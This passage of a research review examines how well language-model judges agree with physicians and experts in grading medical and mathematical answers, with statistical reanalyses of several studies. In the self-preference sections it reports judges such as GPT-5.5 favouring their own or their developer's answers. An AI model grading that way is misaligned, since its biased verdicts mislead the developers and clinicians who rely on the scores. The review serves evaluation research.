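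Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority's label became the key. When all three chose different labels, two more clinicians labelled the statement, and if they disagreed too, a group discussion settled it. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

VeriFact is the researchers' automatic version of the same task. It retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record, and a judge model, also Llama 3.1 70B, compares the statement with them. According to one summary, a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this as not supported because the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason.

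The medical journal NEJM AI published the study in December 2025. The published version covers 13,070 statements, according to the documentation of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reported that VeriFact agreed with the key on up to 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the comparison suggests VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task, though VeriFact's figure there was 92.7%.

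The preprint's breakdown shows that VeriFact's headline figure of 92.7% is for sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% is for atomic claims. VeriFact was also compared with the panel's majority vote, whereas the clinicians were compared with one another. The table corrects for both differences, using statements from the model-written summaries.

| Statements | Two clinicians agree | Expected from a judge equal to one clinician | VeriFact |
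|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 84.7% to 90.0% | 92.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.5% to 92.9% | 88.8% |

The expected range assumes a choice between two labels and depends on how the clinicians' disagreements are distributed. If every statement is equally hard and the clinicians' errors are independent, as in the invented panel described earlier, a judge as good as one clinician scores at the top of the range. If all the disagreements fall on statements where each clinician is equally likely to choose either label, voting doesn't make the key more reliable, and the judge scores no higher than a second clinician would.

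VeriFact scores above the whole range on sentences, so it probably predicted the panel's verdict better than a single clinician. Its score on atomic claims is at the very bottom of the range, so there it was no better than a clinician and perhaps worse. Both figures are the best of many configurations that the researchers tried, so they slightly overstate VeriFact's performance.

The preprint's agreement coefficients imply that clinicians marked roughly nine in ten statements from the model-written summaries as supported. A program that always answered "supported" would therefore have scored about 90% on these statements, and it might have beaten VeriFact on the atomic claims.

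A fact-checker is meant to find unsupported statements, and the clinicians usually disagreed about which statements those were. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed on it only 31% to 34% of the time. That rate is low partly because the selection excludes every statement that all three considered supported. But the preprint's figures imply that all three chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the selected statements, so the key for most of the possible errors rests on a split vote.

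Agreement was lower throughout on the summaries written by clinicians. The clinicians who wrote them knew things that the database doesn't contain, such as what the patient said at the bedside. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 73.3% of the atomic claims from these summaries and 66.6% of the sentences. VeriFact often answered "not supported" where the clinicians' key had "not addressed". When these two labels were merged, VeriFact agreed with the key on about 79% of statements.

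The claim that VeriFact exceeds clinicians holds only for whole sentences from model-written summaries, and only when measured by agreement with a majority vote. The Llama model that judged those sentences also wrote the summaries, so it may have made the same mistake about the record in both tasks. The published version added judges from three other model families. The dataset includes each clinician's own labels, so researchers could still run the fair comparison, which scores VeriFact and one clinician against the remaining clinicians.

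### Seven physicians and a jury of ten models

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians with language models as judges of discharge summaries. For each of 30 patients at Stanford, senior physicians chose three facts that a summary had to include. Two AI systems each wrote a summary for every patient. Seven attending physicians then judged whether each fact was present, and so did a jury of ten language models, which decided by majority vote.

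The researchers scored each physician against the majority of the other six and averaged the results. They scored the jury against the majority of all seven. On the summaries by the first system, which ran on GPT-4o, Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for the average physician and 0.81 for the jury.

The researchers had decided in advance to run a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper or simpler treatment isn't meaningfully worse than the standard one. They first set a margin of 0.10 in kappa, then checked whether the data ruled out the jury being worse than a physician by more than that. The jury's kappa was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.29. The whole interval lies above −0.10, so the jury passes. The interval also includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that the jury is better.

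This design is fairer than VeriFact's because the physicians and the jury are both scored against a panel, and no physician's own vote helps their score. The jury still has a small advantage because it is scored against a majority of seven, which is more reliable than the majority of six used for each physician. If each physician is right 85% of the time and errors are independent, which would fit the kappa of 0.67, the extra vote raises the jury's score by about 0.02.

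That is small beside a lead of 0.15, but it is as large as the jury's whole lead on the second system, which ran on DeepSeek-R1. That lead was 0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.15. The lower end is beyond the margin, which would usually mean the jury failed the test. Grolleau and colleagues nevertheless report that it passed, with a P value below 0.001. (The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the jury were really worse by the full margin.) An interval this wide implies a P value of about 0.03 or 0.04, so the evidence from the second system is much weaker than reported.

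The task was also simpler than most clinical judgments. The physicians had already decided which facts mattered, and the jury only had to check whether a summary contained them. Physicians could still reasonably disagree about whether a fact was present. For example, one key fact was that the patient went home on treatment to prevent blood clots and with anaemia (haemoglobin 9 g/dL). If a summary mentions the treatment and the anaemia but not the haemoglobin level, one physician may count the fact as present and another as missing.

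The jury agreed with the physicians substantially more than any of its ten members did alone, so its score doesn't apply to a single judge model. A cheaper jury of three models also passed the test on the first system's summaries.

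## Clinical studies that measure only agreement with physicians

VeriFact's clinicians checked statements against a patient's record, and MedFactEval's physicians looked for listed facts in a summary. Many other clinical studies have nothing comparable to check against. In these studies, a physician and a judge model each decide whether a chatbot's answer is good enough, and the researchers count how often the two agree without establishing whether either is right.

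Studies that measure only agreement with physicians show, at most, that a judge model can replace a physician without changing the level of agreement. They show this if the judge agrees with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another. The judge may still be more or less accurate than the physicians, yet such studies are often cited as evidence that judge models match doctors. This matters because researchers rely on physicians' ratings to justify grading on a large scale. For example, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a judge on physicians' ratings of 110 cases, then used it to grade 3,040 reports on 190 others.

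### HealthBench's check of its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric that physicians wrote. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 reads a model's answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

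To check this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. It measured agreement by macro F1, which starts from a score for each of the two marks:

F1 for "met" = 2 × (cases both mark "met") / (cases the grader marks "met" + cases the physician marks "met")

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because it gives the two marks equal weight, it is less sensitive to imbalance than raw agreement, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out. The HealthBench physicians marked 77% of the cases as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. A grader that assigned marks at random in the same proportions as the physicians would score 0.50.

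GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681). This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because the grader was compared with individual physicians rather than a majority vote.

But the physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases, which implies that when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second did the same only about half the time. In the worst of the benchmark's seven themes, their macro F1 with one another was 0.57, not far above random marking. If every case has one true mark, and the physicians' errors are independent and equally common in both directions, then each physician would be right about 87% of the time and a flawless grader would have a macro F1 of about 0.78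 against their marks. GPT-4.1's 0.71 is between the scores of a typical physician and a flawless grader, but a grader no better than the physicians could also reach it by sharing a few of their mistakes.

The check covered only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, whereas most criteria in the benchmark apply to a single conversation. When Agnoli and colleagues used the grader to audit Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the criteria it marked were single-conversation criteria.

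A criterion can also be wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and found a criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. A grader could mark these criteria exactly as physicians do and still produce a meaningless score.

Hisada and colleagues also compared nine judge configurations with physicians' marks, after a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. All nine agreed with the settled marks more than the physicians agreed with one another, scoring 0.795 to 0.851 against 0.756 on a measure similar to macro F1. Much of that lead comes from using settled marks. If the physicians' errors were independent, each physician was about 86% accurate. If the review also resolved every disagreement correctly, a judge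 exactly as accurate as one physician would match the settled marks on about 84% of the items. Four of the nine configurations were slightly above that level and five were below it. A less reliable review would lower that level, so some of the five may still be as accurate as a physician.

### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, first divided the variation in the physicians' marks in OpenAI's data by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and any inconsistency in a physician's own marking. No physician marked the same case twice, so the size of that inconsistency is unknown.

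A separate group of physicians had already labelled 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the question was clear and the medicine settled, and on 13.4% when the medicine was ambiguous but no information was missing. They disagreed on 28.0% when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) by 2.55, while medical ambiguity had almost no effect, multiplying them by 1.01.

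Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should say so. But when a question omits the patient's age or medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient. Disagreement between a judge and a physician on such a question may therefore come from different assumptions about the patient rather than a medical mistake by the judge.

Missing information still explains little of the disagreement. The uncertainty labels accounted for about 3% of the variation, and most of it remains unexplained.

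### Five clinical tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. Only 11 physicians assigned these scores, which cover answers by 160 clinicians and nine models. The researchers gave judge models the published rubrics and compared their scores with the physicians' on five tasks. Two scores agree if they differ by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for the first two tasks in the table, or by at most 10% of the maximum score for the others.

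| Task | What the score covers | Physicians with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | Whether a list of diagnoses includes the correct one | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Emergency department cases | The same | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
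| Consultation notes | Quality of the summary and explanations | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Management cases | Decisions about tests and treatment | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |

The best judge reached the physicians' level on the emergency cases, the landmark cases and the consultation notes, but fell short on the other two tasks. Claude did well on the consultation notes but judged the landmark cases very poorly.

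Even the three successes are uncertain. When several physicians had scored an answer, the judges were compared with the physicians' reconciled or average score, which usually favours a judge. The judge's lead on the consultation notes, 82% to 77% on about 250 notes, could also be due to chance. On weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, the best judge was ahead only on the emergency cases (0.77 against 0.66). The physicians were slightly ahead on the notes (0.83 against 0.81) and clearly ahead on the landmark cases (0.92 against 0.80).

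The judges also disagreed with one another. On the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74% of the maximum, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. The judges' relative strictness also changed with the type of case. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences and the most lenient on the emergency cases.

The case conferences, emergency cases and landmark cases each had a correct diagnosis, while the consultation notes and management cases did not depend on one. A known diagnosis makes a score easier to defend but doesn't fully determine it, because someone still has to decide whether "atrial fibrillation" is close enough when the correct answer is a rare complication of treatment for atrial fibrillation. On the landmark cases, the final diagnosis earns only some of the 19 points.

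Buckley and colleagues then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, on a small sample of the physicians' scores. Training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with the physicians on the landmark cases from 46% to 61%. With so few cases, it probably learned how these physicians used the scale rather than much medicine. The researchers acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the panel's preferences and biases, and that reproducing a study's scores does not re-examine the clinical judgments behind them.

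One of their experiments shows that an answer can score highly without including the correct diagnosis. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a case and had PrecepTron grade its answer. On all four landmark cases they tested, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points within the first 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. In three of the four, its three candidate diagnoses did not include the correct one. For a woman with fever and eye pain, for example, it suggested reactive arthritis, gonorrhoea and giant cell arteritis, but she had an infection of the heart's lining. PrecepTron may have graded more generously than physicians would have, although training had brought it close to the physicians' level of agreement on this task.

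### Specialists comparing answers to real questions

The least favourable result for judge models comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical chatbot, at work, and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which, and chose the better answer on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

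The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs. To compare the resulting rankings with the physicians', Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 when half the pairs match. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across five dimensions. The table converts the average taus into numbers of matching pairs, assuming no ties.

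| Judge | Average tau with the physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Jury of models | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 reversed the physicians' order for 18 pairs of systems, and the jury did so for 16. A judge that put OpenEvidence first on every dimension could reverse at most 15, so both must have disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one dimension.

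The physicians' ranking is a weak standard, though. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their ratings fell within one step of each other on the five-step scale about 75% of the time. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. They took a median of about two minutes to rate a pair on all five dimensions, which is too little time to look up many of the answers' claims.

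Answer length also seems to have mattered. All four systems did better than their opponents on accuracy when they wrote the longer answer. GPT-5.5, which the physicians ranked last on every dimension, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. A longer answer may contain more correct medical information, or it may only look more thorough. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the physicians or the judges assessed GPT-5.5 more accurately.

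The results also call for caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, though the researchers have no affiliation with the company and agreed on the plan for collecting data. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and about half of the 149 who completed the evaluation already had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence also came first among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

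### Answers to half a question

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models. A good answer would mention the gap, include a question about it or express suitable uncertainty, rather than give confident advice as if the message were complete. Four language-model judges, one from each of the models' developers, assessed all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, assessed 50 of them without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts.

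| Rater | Share of the 50 answers rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 clearly differed from the more lenient one. The two clinicians were 18 points apart, farther than any judge was from the more lenient clinician.

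Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. The four judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31. Counting an answer as appropriate when at least two judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with that clinician. Grok alone reached 0.55, though the margins of error overlap because the sample was so small.

Much of the judges' leniency may be due to how the messages were shortened, often by cutting them off in the middle of a word. On the 38 answers to these visibly broken messages, the stricter clinician approved 42% and the judges an average of 74%. On the other 12, where the message ended naturally, the clinician approved 83% and the judges 79%. The clinician may have expected a model to point out that the message had broken off, while the judges accepted sensible advice. Afrasyab also judged that 14 of the 33 different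 messages behind the 50 answers could still be answered after the cut. The study is good evidence that these judges and this clinician applied different standards, but weaker evidence that the judges overlook danger in ordinary consultations.

### Testing the explanations

Judges matched physicians in some of these studies and not in others. The data give only limited support to the idea that judges succeed when the criteria are concrete and fail when the question is holistic, such as which of two answers is more useful. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on criteria that call for a value judgment, but their model of the criteria's wording and the answers' length explained only about 1% of the disagreement. In Buckley and colleagues' study, the 19-point rubric for the landmark cases is very specific, yet the three judges' agreement with physicians ranged from 28%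 to 68%.

An eye-care study also fits the idea poorly. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers to patients' questions for accuracy, empathy and completeness. A panel of judge models, which also had a reference answer from the senior doctor, rated the same answers. On accuracy, the panel's kappa was 0.79 with the senior doctor and 0.75 with the trainee, compared with 0.66 between the two doctors. The panel's kappas were higher than the doctors' by a similar margin on empathy, which sounds like the least concrete of the three qualities. On completeness, the raters had only to decide whether the answer addressed all, some or none of the patient's medical questions, yet the panel's kappas were 0.44 and 0.47, below the doctors' 0.57.

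Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, has better support but is not universal. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. Adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency reduces the gap from 16 points to 11, and the remaining gap could be due to chance for this one model. Across all four models, the preference for answers from the judge's own developer was statistically significant (p = 0.04). GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models for safe behaviour when it was the only judge, and third when the other three judged.

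Feng and colleagues also report marked self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference on four of their five tasks and found no systematic effect, so it can't explain why judges fell short on those four. Self-preference also can't fully explain the tau of −0.20. If GPT-5.5 had copied the physicians' rankings but moved itself from last place to first on every dimension, it would have reversed 15 of the 30 pairs, giving a tau of zero.

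The difference between strict and lenient physicians has the clearest support. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026), two physicians checked a judge's verdicts on 100 answers to questions about patients' records. The lenient physician accepted an answer if its core matched a clinician's reference answer, while the strict one required complete agreement in substance. The lenient physician accepted 26 answers, the strict one 13 and the judge 14. The judge's agreement was almost perfect with the strict physician (kappa 0.96) but mediocre with the lenient one (0.57). One answer gave only one of five required cancer-screening recommendations. The lenient physician gave it credit and the strict one did not, and both decisions follow from reasonable readings of "correct".

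This seems to conflict with the HealthBench data, where the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. But Basu deliberately gave the two physicians different standards, while OpenAI's physicians all applied the same written criteria. One unusually strict physician can also decide the result of a study with two raters but has little influence among 186.

Rankings are also unstable when the systems are closely matched. On accuracy, Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred Claude and Gemini almost exactly as often as their opponents, with margins of −1.5 and −2.1 percentage points. The order of those two is close to a coin toss, but it affects tau as much as the order of the best and worst systems. Reversing it on all five dimensions would add five pairs to the 15 that the most extreme self-preference could reverse, for a tau of −0.33. Self-preference and close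 matches together could therefore produce GPT-5.5's tau of −0.20, although the published averages don't show how much each contributed. Chance can't explain every reversal, because the physicians separated Claude and Gemini by about 17 points on clinical utility.

When systems differ widely, by contrast, their ranking can stay similar even if many individual verdicts change. Hisada and colleagues ranked 18 models using both the localised rubrics and a plain translation of the originals. The models' scores on the localised rubrics ranged from 0.29 to 0.63. For the same answers, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed between the two versions. The two overall rankings still had a tau of 0.82 because, as with the olympiad proofs, differences on single answers partly cancel in a model's average.

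## Experiments that give the judge an expert's answer

In the eye-care study, the judge models had a reference answer by the senior ophthalmologist. Many of the other judges described so far had only the question and the answers they were judging. Judging with a reference answer is a different task from judging without one, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

In one accounting question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to find the expense it should record for the first nine months. The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives $7,875. A judge that is given this figure can reject an answer of $3,000 by comparing two numbers. Without it, the judge has to calculate the expense using the accounting rule for such leases. Luong and colleagues'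 automatic grader for final answers is given the correct answer, and they describe its job as mostly matching formats. But papers on grading with and without the correct answer both report "agreement with human experts", so people can easily cite a result about matching as evidence of a judge's subject knowledge.

### The same answers, graded with and without a reference

The lease question comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026). Nine financial analysts supplied 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected the reference answers themselves. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear majority verdict.

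Five of the six models also served as judges. In one task, they marked single answers. In the other, they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. If a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, the researchers counted a tie.

People had already marked each judge's own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions the judge answered correctly from those it didn't. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the human verdicts on pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa.

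| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
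| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all four judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Writing its own answer first helped GPT-4o when that answer was right and probably hurt when it was wrong. A human-written reference closed most of the gap.

The results for single answers are harder to interpret, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on the questions it couldn't answer and only 0.59 on those it could. This is probably because most models got the easier questions right, so few answers were wrong.

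*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why a judge's own ability to answer the question matters. Unaided judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were judging. In 39.1% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution also contained a mistake.

The link between solving and checking is stronger for some kinds of question than for others. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models generally check well on the tasks they solve well, but some tasks are easier to check than others. A completed sudoku can be checked by its rows, columns and boxes, whereas checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result: when models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, the share of steps they judged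 correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would score exactly the share it had got right.

### A weaker judge with a reference

Given a human-written reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 on single answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached only 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own answer as the reference. On pairs of answers, Qwen's advantage almost disappeared. Its F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o without a reference and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own answer.

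The design favours judges that have the reference. The human graders could see it too, and were told to treat it as correct even when they found an error in it. A judge that followed a wrong reference would therefore agree with them. The results show how well a judge applies a reference, which is the same as accuracy only if the reference is right.

The analysts checked their reference answers, but small errors remain. One published example gives 33.24% for a division that comes to 33.26%, though the error is harmless because both figures round to 33%.

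### What happens when the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges wrong or irrelevant references. The figures below pool the results from all five judges and cover only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa with the human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had marked correct | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
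| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the first two rows overlap, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter much more than whether a person wrote it. An expert could save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing a new one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likewise reports that references from several leading models improved the accuracy of 11 open-source judges.

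The judges did worse with an incorrect reference than with none, but they didn't always follow the incorrect one. One edited reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the error and accepted a correct answer that contradicted the reference, although the prompt described it as always correct.

Newer models may follow reference answers more closely, even when the answers are wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with false ones and counted how often judges still gave the verdict that fit the reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen false answer, GPT-4o did so 49.8% of the time and GPT-5 95.3%. With plausible false answers, the figures were 77.1% and 98.1%. Lee and colleagues count overriding the reference as a failure, because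 the judge's task is to apply it. But GPT-5 would pass on nearly every mistake in the references, which is a problem for anyone who wants true verdicts.

### Solutions and marking schemes for hard problems

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, use the term "privileged information" for material that the judge sees and the answering models don't. In their main test, human experts and judge models compared the same 136 pairs of solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The preferences of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a Spearman correlation with the experts' of about 0.34 without the correct solution and 0.71 with it, where 1 means the same order throughout. Smaller models with the solution also beat every judge without it.

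Much of the gain may come from knowing the final answer. A simple program that checked only final answers reached 0.60, and just three of the judges given full solutions did better. Zhou and colleagues write that the best judge approaches the quality of human experts, but they don't report how well two experts agreed with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written one of the two solutions in every pair. In a separate test on questions about images, giving a judge extra information did not reduce its preference for its own answers.

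The paper's opening also names graduate-level physics as a subject where judges are unreliable. But its experiment with graduate-level science questions gave hints to the models answering them and scored their answers against known final answers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a reference solution helps a judge grade physics.

General guidance raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. For chat and safety questions, a model had derived this guidance from answers that people had rated, so it may have conveyed the raters' tastes as well as useful knowledge. On the image questions, guidelines raised the same judge's correlation with crowd workers only from 0.28 to 0.32, while a reference answer raised it to 0.57.

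For proofs, the most useful aid was a marking scheme, which lists the steps of a solution and the points for each. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the judges' scores and the experts'.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
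|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Here a marking scheme did not always let a weaker judge beat a stronger one without it, since a judge has to be able to follow a proof to use a list of its steps. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme beat GPT-5 without one, but GPT-4o with a marking scheme still had a larger average error than GPT-5 without one.

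In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, giving GPT-5 the official solution made no real difference, but judges there only had to pass or fail each proof. To score on a seven-point scale, a judge also needs the number of points each step is worth, which is a convention that can't be worked out from mathematical ability alone. The experts had used the same marking schemes when they scored the proofs, so a judge with the scheme was applying their conventions.

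A single reference solution can also make a judge too narrow. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that multi-step grading with several reference solutions gave much better results than single-step grading.

### The test that 27 judges passed

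*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave every rater a reference answer. Trained annotators with degrees and relevant experience compared 1,994 answers with the references, three annotators to each answer. The questions covered subjects such as technical support and company documents. An answer scored 1 if it fully matched the reference, 0.5 if it matched in part and 0 if it did not match. Pairs of annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.80. Then 54 judge models did the same task.

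To pass, a judge's scores first had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. This removed 18 judges. Because correlation ignores consistent harshness or leniency, the second step uses kappa:

z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with one another) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if *z* is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones, and all 27 passed.

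The test usefully compares judges with individual people, not with a majority vote. But its standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and the human baseline changes with the judge being tested. As a result, Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. Only five of the 27 judges reached the annotators' own average of 0.80.

The test also doesn't measure knowledge of the subject. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, was "super-consistent", while GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 failed the test. Llama 3 is unlikely to have had more knowledge than those newer models, which may have awarded half marks more strictly or more leniently than the annotators did.

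The test also doesn't measure whether the verdicts were true. Han and colleagues say they can't tell whether the "super-consistent" judges were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying. The study shows that many models can compare an answer with a reference about as consistently as trained people can, but it can't show how they would grade without a reference.

### One reference for many answers

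An expert who spends an hour on a reference answer can use it to grade any number of models, including models that don't exist yet, whereas an expert who labels answers directly has to judge each new one. The physician-written criteria in HealthBench are reusable in the same way.

The drawback is that a mistake in the reference affects the grading of every answer to that question. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of MT-Bench's original references, which GPT-4 wrote, and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference lost a minus sign and gave 0, so a judge relying on it would mark every correct answer wrong.

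Testing more models doesn't average these errors out. As with any flawed answer key, they keep even a perfect model from getting a full score, and they narrow the measured gaps between models.

References can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against reference lists led to five wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly because the lists left out acceptable answers. A match with a reference is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong. Some of the most important questions have no reference. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the peer review of new theorems as an example.

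### Judges that can answer most questions themselves

GPT-4o could answer only 68% of the finance questions in *No Free Labels*. Krumdick and colleagues kept the original six models in their 2026 revision, so the study doesn't show how current judges would do.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which only one answer in each pair is correct. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 94.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 93.1% of the time when it could reason first. Judges this accurate make few errors on such questions for an expert's answer to correct.

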